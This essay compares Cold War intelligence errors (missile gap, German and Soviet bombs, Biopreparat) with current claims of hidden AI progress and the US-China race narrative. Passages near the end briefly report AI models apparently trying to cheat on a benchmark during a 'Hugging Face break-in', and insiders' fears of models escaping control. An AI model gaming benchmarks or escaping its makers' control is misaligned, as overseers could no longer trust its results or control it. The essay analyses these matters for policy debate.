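In February 1960, US intelligence agencies expected the Soviets to have 35 to 50 times as many ICBM launchers in mid-1961 as they actually had. The Arms Control Association gives an even lower Soviet count of two missiles at the end of 1960. The United States had its first working ICBM in September 1959 and never had fewer than the Soviet Union during the supposed missile gap.

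### Why the forecasts were too high

In *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, the February 1960 estimate, the Air Force's intelligence chief argued that Soviet leaders would not be satisfied with deterring an attack and wanted "decisive military superiority". He worked out how many missiles they would need for that and assumed they would build them. The other agencies also calculated what the Soviets would need, but thought Soviet leaders would settle for less.

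The Air Force also had something to gain, since a larger Soviet force was an argument for more American bombers and missiles. Democrats, including John F. Kennedy, used the Air Force's figures against the Eisenhower administration in the 1960 election. The Arms Control Association thinks it is hard to be sure about anybody's motives. The low forecasts weren't necessarily disinterested either, because the Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money.

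An earlier mistake suggests that habits of thought mattered as well as interests. According to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022), American analysts in 1955 forecast nearly 800 Soviet heavy bombers by 1960 because they assumed the Soviets would want a fleet like America's. In 1960 the agencies put the real number at about 135. British analysts saw much the same raw intelligence on missiles and forecast the ICBM force better, so the evidence alone does not explain the American error. But the British did poorly on shorter-range missiles, so it is hard to credit them with a better method overall.

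The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the error. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and in June CIA analysts accepted this as fact, according to Parkinson and Potter. When his son asked why he was exaggerating, he answered that the number of missiles mattered less than what Americans believed about Soviet power. Fearon's theory predicts this kind of bluff from a weaker state.

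The Soviets' first ICBM flew well but was a poor weapon because its fuel had to be kept extremely cold and could not stay in the missile for long, and each launcher needed a huge amount of equipment. Around 1958 Soviet leaders seem to have decided to build very few and wait for a better model. American analysts saw continued tests of the rocket and took them as a sign that the Soviets would deploy it widely.

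### How satellites settled the dispute

Some American analysts noticed early that the expected traces of a large Soviet missile force were missing. In August 1959 a panel of outside experts found that there had been only 15 Soviet missile tests since its last meeting, when it had expected 20 to 30. At the CIA, Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow asked American contractors what it takes to deploy missiles on a large scale. They concluded that a force of 500 would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories, and they could find no sign of such an effort.

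The Air Force replied that the agencies had not looked in the right places. It had its own list of suspected launch sites, which it shared with the other agencies only after a formal request. A working group then assessed about 95 locations. It confirmed only the known test range, rated no other site as probable and listed four as possible.

The two sides disagreed about the probability that outsiders would have noticed a hidden system ($d$ in the earlier calculation on missing traces). The Air Force thought it was low because American U-2 spy planes had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union, while the Army thought it was high. In *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the August 1960 estimate, the Army's intelligence chief complained that his colleagues were treating the lack of evidence as uninformative, and said this led to "unrealistic over-estimation".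 He was right, although his own forecast for mid-1963 was still more than twice the real figure.

A U-2 flight might have settled the argument over the missile gap in May 1960, but the Soviets shot it down on its way to photograph two suspected launch sites. The main evidence came from Corona, a satellite that dropped its film back to earth and returned its first usable pictures in August 1960. In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, reported that the gap was a hoax. That summer, Corona's pictures showed two ICBM complexes. In September, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The Air Force still dissented, but the agencies' new forecast for mid-1963 was correct.

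Secrecy limited what Eisenhower could say in public about the missile gap, but the CIA history shows that the U-2 photographs also left real doubt about whether the gap existed. This contradicts the common account, repeated in International Policy Digest's *Cyber Weapons Gap*, that he knew all along the gap was fictional but could not say so without exposing the spy flights. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, rejects the story that officials kept Kennedy in the dark until he became president.

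Alarm about Soviet missiles and satellites led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, according to *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's overview of a CIA document collection. It also led to more money for science education. The head of the Strategic Air Command wanted 10,000 Minuteman missiles, and the United States eventually built about 1,000. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, since the Soviets did have a working ICBM. But the build-up continued after September 1961, when officials knew that the United States was ahead.

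The correction may also have done harm. In October 1961 the Kennedy administration announced that the United States was far stronger than the Soviet Union. Khrushchev had many medium-range missiles, and a year later some of them were in Cuba. Historians disagree about how much he was trying to make up for his shortage of ICBMs, but the sequence fits Baliga and Sjöström's argument that a state that can no longer rely on doubt about its strength for protection may seek real weapons instead.

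### The German atomic bomb

Allied scientists had good reasons to fear a German atomic bomb. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and Germany still had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. When Germany invaded Norway in 1940, it captured the only large plant for heavy water, a material useful in reactors.

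The German army started a uranium project in 1939. But by mid-1942 German officials had concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time for the war, and they kept only a small research effort. That same year the United States began the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion, roughly a thousand times what Germany spent.

The Allies sent a unit called Alsos into Europe behind their advancing armies to find out how close Germany was to an atomic bomb. In November 1944, in Strasbourg, its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of Heisenberg's closest colleagues. He concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. In April 1945 the unit found the best German reactor, which had never sustained a chain reaction, in a cave under a church in Haigerloch.

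The American atomic bomb programme began out of fear of a German bomb, but it continued after that fear had gone. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left at the end of 1944, when he learned that the Germans had given up their own bomb project, but almost all his colleagues stayed. Goudsmit recalled telling an officer that it was good the United States would not need to use its bomb now. The officer answered that if the country had one, it would use it. By then the project had its own staff, factories and military plans, and the target was Japan. Einstein later said that he would not have supported the work if he had known that the Germans would fail.

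German scientists wrongly assumed that they were ahead of the Allies in nuclear research. In August 1945 the British were holding ten of the leading ones in a country house and secretly recording their conversations. When the group heard about Hiroshima, Heisenberg at first did not believe that the weapon was an atomic bomb.

### The Soviet bomb of 1949

Four years later American analysts made the opposite mistake. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and on 3 September an American weather plane picked up radioactive dust from it over the Pacific. On 20 September, before news of the test had reached everyone, a CIA memorandum gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one. President Truman announced the Soviet test three days later.

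Analysts thought a shortage of uranium would hold the Soviets back. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, tried to buy up the world's best ore and suggested that the Soviets might need up to 20 years to build a bomb. But the Soviets found ore in East Germany and Central Asia, and Stalin gave the project almost unlimited resources. Spies at Los Alamos, including Klaus Fuchs, also gave them the American design. Because they were copying that design, estimates of how long they would take to invent a bomb themselves did not apply. Some physicists guessed four or five years in 1945 and were about right.

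This mistake also influenced Truman's order in January 1950 to go ahead with work on the hydrogen bomb. In the years after, analysts who had underestimated Soviet science were probably more willing to believe high forecasts of Soviet bombers and missiles.

### Soviet biological weapons

The Soviet biological weapons programme was the best-kept of these secrets. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning such weapons, then expanded its programme under Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made drugs and vaccines. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme, and they developed weapons from anthrax, smallpox and plague.

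In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected a weapons plant, but some respected American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a Soviet biological weapons programme much larger and more advanced than Western agencies had thought. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths.

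The Biopreparat case is the strongest historical support for people who think a government could hide a major project. By Grimes's lowest leak rate, a secret shared by 30,000 people has only about an 18% chance of lasting 15 years. The comparison somewhat overstates how well the secret was kept, because many of Biopreparat's staff believed they worked on defence or medicine, and Western agencies had suspicions. Still, a police state hid the scale of the programme for about 15 years. The buildings looked like pharmaceutical plants from outside, and satellites could not show what was growing in the tanks.

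While American officials were underestimating the same programme inside the Soviet Union, they also raised a false alarm about Soviet weapons abroad. In 1981 they accused the Soviets of supplying a toxin weapon, known as "yellow rain", for use in Laos and Cambodia. Scientists who examined the yellow spots attributed to the weapon found that they consisted largely of pollen and were probably bee droppings.

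Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and intelligence analyst, has argued that American double agents gave Moscow false information suggesting that the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons work. Any Soviet officials who believed it would have had an extra reason to continue their own programme, though nobody has shown that they would otherwise have stopped.

### What the cases have in common

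| Case | What was secret | Who gained from a high estimate | What ended the dispute | Time until correction | What followed from the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile gap | How few missiles the Soviets had | The Air Force, Democratic candidates, Khrushchev | Satellite photographs and a spy | Almost 4 years | A faster American build-up |
| German bomb | How little progress Germany had made | Scientists who wanted an Allied project | Captured papers and laboratories | About 5 years | The atomic bomb |
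| Soviet bomb | The stolen design and the ore supply | Supporters of a larger American arsenal | Radioactive dust | Weeks after the test | Surprise, then a rush to the hydrogen bomb |
| Soviet biological weapons | The size and purpose of Biopreparat | Opponents of arms control | A defector, then an official admission | About 15 years | The Soviet programme grew unchallenged |

New access to evidence settled each dispute. The Army argued well from the absence of traces, but it persuaded hardly anyone until there were photographs. Outsiders corrected their estimates quickly when the secret produced something they could detect from far away, such as a nuclear explosion, and slowly when the evidence was inside a building.

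The missile gap is the clearest example of threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as greater than the evidence supports. Much of it involved no lying. Analysts produced an arbitrary figure for what the Soviets could do, and politicians and reporters turned it into a prediction. The Rumsfeld Commission's 1998 warning to Congress about missiles from North Korea, Iran and Iraq was misread in a similar way. The Arms Control Association's *Rumsfeld Reprise?* recounts that the commission said such countries could threaten the United States within about five years of deciding to do so, or ten for Iraq, and that Americans might not notice the decision. Many people took this as a forecast that the threat would arrive within five years. North Korea first tested an ICBM in 2017, and neither Iran nor Iraq has tested one. But the commission's statement is almost impossible to refute, because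 outsiders can't tell when the five years began.

Corrections can also go too far. The CIA's own *Soviet Strategic Force Development* acknowledges that after the missile gap, American forecasts in the 1960s tended to be too low. By about 1970 the Soviets had more ICBM launchers than the United States. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) complained of a "myth of invariable U.S. overestimation" and argued that the underestimates had lasted far longer than the missile gap. With Iraq, the underestimate came first. Inspectors found in 1991 that its nuclear programme was much further along than Western agencies had believed, which made analysts readier to assume the worst in 2002, when there was almost nothing to find.

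### What a few cases can show

These cases show that a rich government with professional analysts can overestimate a rival by a factor of 35 or more, and that such a mistake can affect what it builds. They can't show how often this happens, because large errors get more attention than estimates that were roughly right. In September 1961, for example, the same agencies found that they had been about right on the number of Soviet medium-range missile launchers, but few people remember this.

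Achen and Snidal (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, made a similar complaint about books that used selected crises to reject a theory of deterrence. They found the books impressive as history but said their way of testing the theory was too biased to be useful. To learn whether governments usually overestimate hidden rivals, a researcher would need a list of all their estimates, drawn up without knowing which were right. The cases also can't show what would have happened without the mistake, since the United States might have built 1,000 Minutemen even with perfect intelligence.

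### Where AI is different

Outsiders judging AI companies have advantages that American analysts lacked in 1960. The CIA could not buy a Soviet missile and fire it, but anybody can test a model that a company sells. Such tests show the minimum the company is capable of, and its usual delay before release gives some idea of how much better its internal models are. Researchers also change jobs for better pay and take what they know with them, whereas the Soviets executed Penkovsky in 1963 for revealing what he knew. A method that gives one AI company a lead is therefore unlikely to stay in that company for 15 years.

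AI companies want publicity, but it helps outsiders judge their capabilities only when outsiders can check the claims, or when a company puts its name to figures that later releases might contradict. Khrushchev also wanted publicity, and his boasts made American estimates of Soviet strength less accurate.

In another respect AI is harder to judge than missiles. Satellites could count launchers, which was most of what analysts wanted to know. A picture of a data centre, like one of a Biopreparat plant, gives a rough idea of its capacity but doesn't show what is being made inside. Theft also matters more. After Soviet spies copied a bomb design, the Soviet Union still needed years and a large industry to build the bomb, whereas someone who stole the files of a finished AI model could run it on far fewer chips than its training took. An estimate that considers only how fast a rival can develop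 its own models could therefore go wrong in the same way as estimates of the Soviet bomb.

All the advantages are weaker for a state project, which might sell nothing and forbid its staff to leave. This applies to many claims about China's AI, although the country's leading companies release models that outsiders can test.

AI also differs from the missile gap in how quickly a lead can become outdated. The missile gap estimate took almost four years to correct, but the Soviet missiles could still be counted at the end of it. Measured leads in AI are only months long. If outsiders took four years to establish how far ahead a hidden model was in 2026, the public would have had something better long before then, and rivals would already have decided how much safety work to skip in order to catch up.

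## How claims of hidden AI are used in policy and public debate

Officials, lobbyists and company executives often want a decision long before anyone can test their claims about hidden AI. In the United States, the longest-running claims are about China, and some are old enough to compare with what later became public.

### A contest that was "already a done deal"

Nicolas Chaillan, the US Air Force's first chief software officer, resigned in September 2021. A month later he told the Financial Times that the United States would have no chance against China in 15 to 20 years and that the contest was "already a done deal". He expected China to dominate through AI and cyber capabilities. He blamed Pentagon bureaucracy and the reluctance of companies such as Google to work with the military. Chaillan wanted people with technical experience to run the Pentagon's software projects.

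Chaillan had seen the Pentagon's software from the inside, so he was a good witness to American weaknesses, but he gave the public no evidence it could check about China. He also said he planned to brief Congress, partly in classified sessions, which invited readers to assume that he knew more than he could say.

Thirteen months after the interview, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Chinese companies spent much of 2023 trying to match it. Chaillan was wrong that the contest was over, at least for general-purpose AI. But the 15 to 20 years in his forecast don't end until 2036 at the earliest, so he could still be right about the result. A forecast like that can help justify a request for money now, but nobody can test it until long after the government has spent the money.

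In December 2021 the Pentagon announced a new office to run its data and AI work. It's hard to credit Chaillan with this, because a commission that Congress had set up to study the technology had already warned in March that the military wasn't ready for AI.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like" AGI programme as the first recommendation of its annual report to Congress. It wanted Congress to fund AI, cloud and data centre companies through long-term contracts, and it wanted the Pentagon to give AI the highest priority rating for supplies.

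Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely went through the commission's report and found no evidence for that statement. The commission did document Chinese spending on AI and chips, but a country can spend heavily on AI for factories, surveillance and weapons without trying to build AGI.

Congress didn't create the programme in the months that followed. In November 2025 Trump compared a new programme, the Genesis Mission, to the Manhattan Project, but the mission was meant to apply AI to scientific research at the national laboratories.

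The commission's recommendation prompted Hastings-Woodhouse to work out how a government AGI project could be made less dangerous. Her design includes a division that would track adversaries' AI progress and prepare for the discovery that one of them was building AGI. She also wants the project's leaders to be able to give up the race if they find that they can't build AGI safely. Her project would have to keep checking how strong its rivals were, whereas the commission took the race as a given.

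### DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, wrote in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 at a much lower price. Three days later Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said on CNBC, without giving a source, that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s. He added that it couldn't talk about them because American export controls banned their sale to China.

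SemiAnalysis soon published a similar total. It estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, but that only about 10,000 were H100s. Most of the others were models that Nvidia had designed to comply with export controls.

Many people took the 50,000 as proof that DeepSeek had lied about the 2,048, but the two numbers measure different things. One is a company's whole stock of chips and the other is what it used for a single training run. V3's run took about 2.8 million chip-hours:

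$$\frac{2.8 \text{ million}}{2{,}048} \approx 1{,}370 \text{ hours} \approx 57 \text{ days} \qquad \frac{2.8 \text{ million}}{50{,}000} = 56 \text{ hours}$$

A company with 50,000 chips has no reason to use them all to finish one run in 56 hours. It can use 2,048 of them for two months and the rest for experiments and customers, so both chip counts could be true.

In June 2025 an unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large volumes of H100s and had tried to get round the controls through shell companies in South-East Asia. Nvidia replied that its own review showed that DeepSeek was using lawfully acquired H800s. That September DeepSeek's researchers said in a Nature paper that they had trained R1 on 512 H800s. They also acknowledged for the first time that the company owned A100s, an older chip that the controls covered, and had used them in early experiments. DeepSeek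 did have chips it hadn't mentioned, but Wang's claim that it had 50,000 H100s remains unconfirmed.

The estimate was useful to both sides of the argument over export controls. Amodei cited it in his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, which argued for keeping and strengthening the controls. Opponents could answer that controls which let 50,000 chips through weren't working. Investors reacted more to the low cost that DeepSeek had published, since China would be a greater threat to Nvidia's sales if it could do without smuggled chips than if it needed them. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value on 27 January.

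US policy on chip exports to China didn't move in one direction afterwards. In April 2025 the government began to require licences for sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, but it relented that summer and later allowed sales of the much stronger H200 under conditions. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take this loosening as a sign that the United States itself hasn't consistently been racing. A government that believed China had a hidden lead would be unlikely to sell it chips that could extend that lead.

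### The case that the race is a story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that China isn't racing the United States to build superintelligence. He concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues agree that the Chinese government doesn't talk or behave in public as if it were trying to build superintelligence first. They also see less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which Rendall and colleagues compare with past groups that had special access to information and exaggerated a foreign threat, as the US Air Force did with the missile gap.

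A secret programme would also look like no race in public, which weakens this argument and is why Rendall and colleagues add "at any rate in public". China's apparent calm is still good evidence against a giant project, which would need chips that China is short of, but it's poor evidence about what a few dozen people are doing in one laboratory. The story also has some basis where companies are concerned. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive had made AGI the company's primary objective.

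Most rhetoric about the AI race doesn't claim a hidden Chinese lead. Trump says "We are leading China, and all others". OpenAI warned in its March 2025 submission to the White House of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", which makes sense only if China is behind. These are claims about a rival's intentions and about how short the American lead is. They are nearly as hard to check as claims about secret models, and a weak Chinese product doesn't refute them, which is an advantage for the speaker.

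In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) focuses more on how people use the AI race to argue against regulation than on whether the race is real. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country has to give up safety rules to stay ahead. One example is a 2025 attempt to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years, which supporters said was necessary to avoid losing to China. The House passed the measure in May, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

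Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that the rivalry is real, then examines what must be true for the sacrifice to make sense:

- A lead must last. He answers that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months.
- Regulation must slow developers down a lot. He answers that clear rules often help, because companies and investors dislike uncertainty.
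- Getting ahead without rules must make a country safer. He answers that unregulated AI would help foreign propagandists now and makers of biological weapons later, and might eventually produce systems that nobody can control.

His evidence on the first point is old and was always incomplete. The gap he cites is between public models in early 2025, so it leaves out whatever either side was holding back. American companies have since sped up, and the figures from November 2026 show that their unreleased models are some months ahead of the ones they sell. No comparable figures exist for Chinese companies' internal models. The real gap could be larger or smaller than the public one, which also limits what hawks can conclude from it.

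Rendall and colleagues add that the story can be self-fulfilling. If Chinese leaders come to believe that the United States is racing to dominate them, they may feel forced to race as well. Racing also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder to show that the original fear was wrong. Rendall and colleagues think a nuclear-armed state would be more likely to risk war over AI if it could see that its rival's systems were rapidly improving themselves. At present, many officials dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which keeps that danger low. A convincing rumour of a breakthrough could increase it, even if the rumour were false.

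### What the hawks can answer

Hawks reasonably reply that nobody should presume a closed rival is behind. Western agencies underestimated the Soviet atomic bomb and biological weapons programs. And if a small lead could become permanent, a government that waited for proof of a rival's lead would receive that proof too late.

Amadori and colleagues argue that a small lead might matter a great deal because, once AI systems do most AI research, the leader has better researchers than its rivals and pulls away. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Abiri's best evidence, that the gap closes in a year, is not reassuring if the race is decided within months.

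The faster research moves, the more progress a lead of a given length represents. If an industry moves at twice its old pace, a company with a three-month lead is ahead by six months of progress at the old pace. If AI research ran at ten times the old pace, the same three months would equal two and a half years. Even Ó hÉigeartaigh concedes that a leader may at some point be able to keep its advantage permanently.

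There is little sign that any company has pulled too far ahead for its rivals to catch up. In a pitch deck that TechCrunch reported on in 2023, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would have such a lead. At the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic are still months apart at most, and METR's figures are compatible with each having made the same gains at different times. That could change quickly, and the hawks' case is mostly about the future.

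Their case does justify acting without proof, but how much it justifies depends on the cost of acting. Let $p$ be the chance that the rival wins a decisive lead if the other side holds back, and $L$ the harm if it does. Suppose that racing removes a share $r$ of that chance but adds a chance $d$ of losing control of AI, with harm $D$. Racing is then worthwhile only if

$$r\,p\,L > d\,D$$

If losing control of AI and losing to a rival are equally bad, and racing halves the rival's chance of winning decisively, then racing is justified only when that chance, $p$, is more than twice the risk of losing control that racing adds, $d$. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials might tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind. If $d$ is 10%, $p$ would have to be above 20%, and a bare suspicion about a closed country isn't enough evidence for that estimate.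 Better intelligence and protecting models against theft add almost nothing to $d$, so even a 1% chance of a hidden rival could justify them.

The formula also holds only if racing doesn't affect how hard the rival tries. If racing instead provokes the rival and doubles $p$, halving the doubled chance only returns it to its original value, and racing adds the danger of losing control.

Aschenbrenner also argues that a large lead is good for safety because the leader can use some of that time for extra precautions. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China wouldn't attack first and that Washington would choose to use its lead that way. The argument also requires the leader to know how large its lead is. A government that believes its rival may be hiding AI progress can't tell how many months it can safely use for precautions, and will be tempted to use none.

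### One report, opposite conclusions

The Axios report of 24 November 2026 brought the argument over hidden AI into American party politics within a day. In *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, Mills (2026) collected several senators' responses to her own story. Mark Kelly wanted safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies. Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until next year when the alarm was "nearly universal", although Mills had described an internal debate. Bernie Sanders wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development immediately. Texas congressman Greg Casar said the American people "deserve to hear directly from these employees", according to IBTimes UK.

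Left-wing outlets made the story sound more alarming. Raw Story ran the headline *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026), but its source, Mills, wrote about a dispute inside two companies, not about public horror.

Other commentators read the same report as a sales trick. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026), a ZeroHedge article, opens with "AI FUD is back" (FUD stands for fear, uncertainty and doubt), then summarises Mills's report quite fairly. It is suspicious because Anthropic had just raised $94 billion in its stock market listing and both companies were urging rivals to accept shared limits. It repeats the charge that such scares keep competitors out of a trillion-dollar industry.

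| Who | What they took from the report | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly | Insiders are sounding the alarm | Safeguards and independent examiners |
| Casar | Employees know things the public should hear | Employees speaking publicly |
| Sanders | AI could soon escape its makers' control | A pause in development |
| ZeroHedge | The companies are frightening people again | Suspicion of the limits they propose |
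| Some of Mills's sources | The models are too dangerous to sell | Keeping them inside the companies |

If companies stop selling their best models for safety reasons, as in the last row, they will permanently have AI that the public can't use or test, which would make the original suspicion true. Mills quotes Anthropic's objection that a model isn't safe just because it stays internal. According to Freedom Bunker, the most worried researchers think even using such models in-house is very risky.

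Nobody outside the companies could check the report, so each reader could keep the view they already had. The sceptics' reply predated the report. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, had said in May 2025 that Anthropic hyped its concerns "to a level that there's simply no evidence for". In October 2025 he accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning it wanted rules that would burden its competitors. In September 2026 he told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the worry about AI was "becoming a panic". A week after the Axios report, Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) cited his old remarks as proof of his foresight.

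Sacks has a point about incentives, since a large company can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small one. The bill Anthropic proposed would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, and such a high threshold suits a company that wants to look responsible at little cost. But limits on the strongest models would cost Anthropic and OpenAI more than anyone else. And Sacks said in 2025 that there was no evidence, more than a year before the Hugging Face break-in and METR's findings.

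He uses an unverified threat himself. In August 2026 he attacked a plan for official testing of models before release, saying "China's gonna win if we do this". He supported this by pointing out that American regulators take years to approve aircraft and drugs, which is evidence that regulation can be slow but doesn't show that China would win.

When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned of catastrophe, David Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, an opinion piece by Wilcox (2026), adds that a communications firm had been seeking interviews for Coxon. The firm's involvement shows that somebody wanted his warning to be widely heard, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

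Tom's Hardware reported that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said "we have to shut the labs down" if their models prove unsafe, but also said that such fears are a distraction. Nvidia sells AI chips, so he has a stake in the second opinion.

Some of the lawmakers' proposals depend more on the report's accuracy than others. Independent examiners would be useful whether Mills's sources were right or exaggerating, because they could find out which. Casar's idea would also be useful either way, if the employees could speak freely about test results. A pause would make sense if the sources are right but would sacrifice a great deal if they aren't, so justifying one requires evidence that the report lacks.

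### Models that are "too honest"

In another theory, companies are holding back strong models, but not for the reason they give. In *We're Being Fed a Half-Truth About AI Progress*, a newsletter post from August 2026, healthranger argues that companies can't release their best systems because these are "too honest". He says the models have developed their own moral codes and refuse to repeat establishment opinions. He wants people to run uncensored models on their own computers, and ends by recommending an AI engine he built himself.

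His main example is an unreleased "soft AGI" system at OpenAI that scored 20% on the ARC-AGI puzzles. That score would have been weak evidence of hidden AGI even at the time. In July 2026, a month before his post, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 30% on the newest version. He also treats the Hugging Face break-in as a sign of an "independent will". But by his description the models were trying to cheat on a benchmark, which is inconsistent with being unusually honest.

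Companies may restrict the released version of a model more than the internal one, as the theory holds, but this does not suggest that the restrictions are there to hide opinions. Sanders and healthranger both start from the claim that companies keep powerful models to themselves, yet Sanders wants to stop the development of such models, while healthranger wants everybody to have them.

### Andreessen's account of a plan to classify AI

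In December 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen said on Bari Weiss's podcast that Biden administration officials had told him in meetings that spring not to bother funding AI start-ups, because the government intended to control the technology through two or three large companies. By his account, when he objected that the mathematics behind AI was already public, the officials answered that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the nuclear era and could do the same to this mathematics. He said that these meetings helped persuade him to support Trump.

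If the account is accurate, it describes an intention, not an existing system. People who already believe in a secret government AI can still cite it as an admission that one exists. Andreessen instead concluded that the government should leave AI companies alone.

The public record does not fit his account well. In July 2024, shortly after the meetings, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency advised against restricting AI models whose files anybody can download, and recommended monitoring the risks instead. An administration that planned to hide the mathematics would be unlikely to endorse publishing the finished models. In January 2025, in its last days, the administration did issue a rule restricting exports of the files of the most powerful closed models, but the rule applied to the models, not to research.

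An official may have used the nuclear comparison to explain what governments can do in an emergency, and Andreessen may have mistaken it for a plan. Or someone may have meant it as a plan that never got far. He was recalling private conversations months later, after joining the other side of the election campaign, and listeners can't tell which version is right. The comparison is also shaky. The United States made information about nuclear weapons secret by law, but universities went on publishing most of nuclear and particle physics.

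### Secrecy as the danger

Kokotajlo's essay for the AI Futures Project gives a strong reason to take the subject seriously, even though many claims of hidden AI have been false. He predicts that whoever builds AGI first will keep it secret for some months, and he thinks the secrecy would be a large part of the danger. He doesn't claim that a company already has AGI hidden away.

If a company kept a powerful AI system secret, a few dozen employees would have to judge whether it was trustworthy. Company leaders and a handful of White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. They would consult few outside experts, because each one might leak information. Kokotajlo expects such a group to end up with a dangerous system that it believes is safe. Even if the system were safe, a tiny number of people would control the most powerful technology in the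 world.

He also explains why a company might tell only the president. If a whistleblower came forward, a president who hadn't been told about the project could immediately shut it down, but one who already knew would probably see the whistleblower as a traitor. So the project could have official approval and still be secret from Congress and the public.

Kokotajlo used to think openness was dangerous because it would make rivals race harder. He now believes they will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out through spying. Formal models of races only partly support him, because disclosure can also make close rivals cut more corners. Kokotajlo would answer that close rivals already know where they stand. If he is wrong about this, openness could speed up the race, and he says he isn't confident.

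His proposals go well beyond what companies have done. He wants companies to publish their best internal scores on all the important measures once their models reach an agreed level. He wants at least ten thousand outside researchers to have monitored access to every model in internal use. He also wants companies to publish their arguments for why a system is safe, and to let employees criticise those arguments publicly without approval. By December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had published some figures on internal models, and METR had worked with Anthropic's data. But METR hadn't worked directly with the unreleased models, and the employees who spoke to Axios did so anonymously.

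Companies train and use AI models in private, and people can ask who checks those models without believing in a secret superintelligence. A sceptic who says that no such system exists may be right and still not address this question. When commentators group the question with conspiracy theories about the Navy shooting down airliners, they make it easier for companies to avoid answering it.

### What the claims changed

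A claim of a hidden lead in AI probably caused a decision if the decision-makers cited the claim and no earlier plan explains the decision. Few decisions meet both conditions.

| Decision | Claim that people connect with it | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| New Pentagon AI office, December 2021 | Chaillan: China has won | Very probably |
| Repeal of Biden's reporting rule, January 2025 | China will overtake a regulated America | Very probably |
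| Licences for H20 sales, April 2025 | DeepSeek's hidden chips | Perhaps, since the controls had been getting stricter since 2022 |
| Attempt to ban state AI laws, 2025 | China will win without the ban | Probably, since companies disliked the laws anyway |
| Andreessen's support for Trump, 2024 | Officials plan to classify AI research | Perhaps not, by his own account |
| Democratic senators' demands, November 2026 | Insiders fear hidden models | Not that week |

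The repeal of the reporting rule is the most revealing case. Biden's 2023 executive order had required developers to notify the government when they planned to train a model with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, and to share their safety test results. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, this was the only binding federal rule aimed at frontier AI development. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, so the panic over DeepSeek can't have been the reason. His party had promised the repeal in its platform the previous summer.

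People who cited the race with China therefore helped remove one of the few ways the government could have learned about hidden models. The rule would have covered the largest training runs, though not every model. By Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fell below the threshold.

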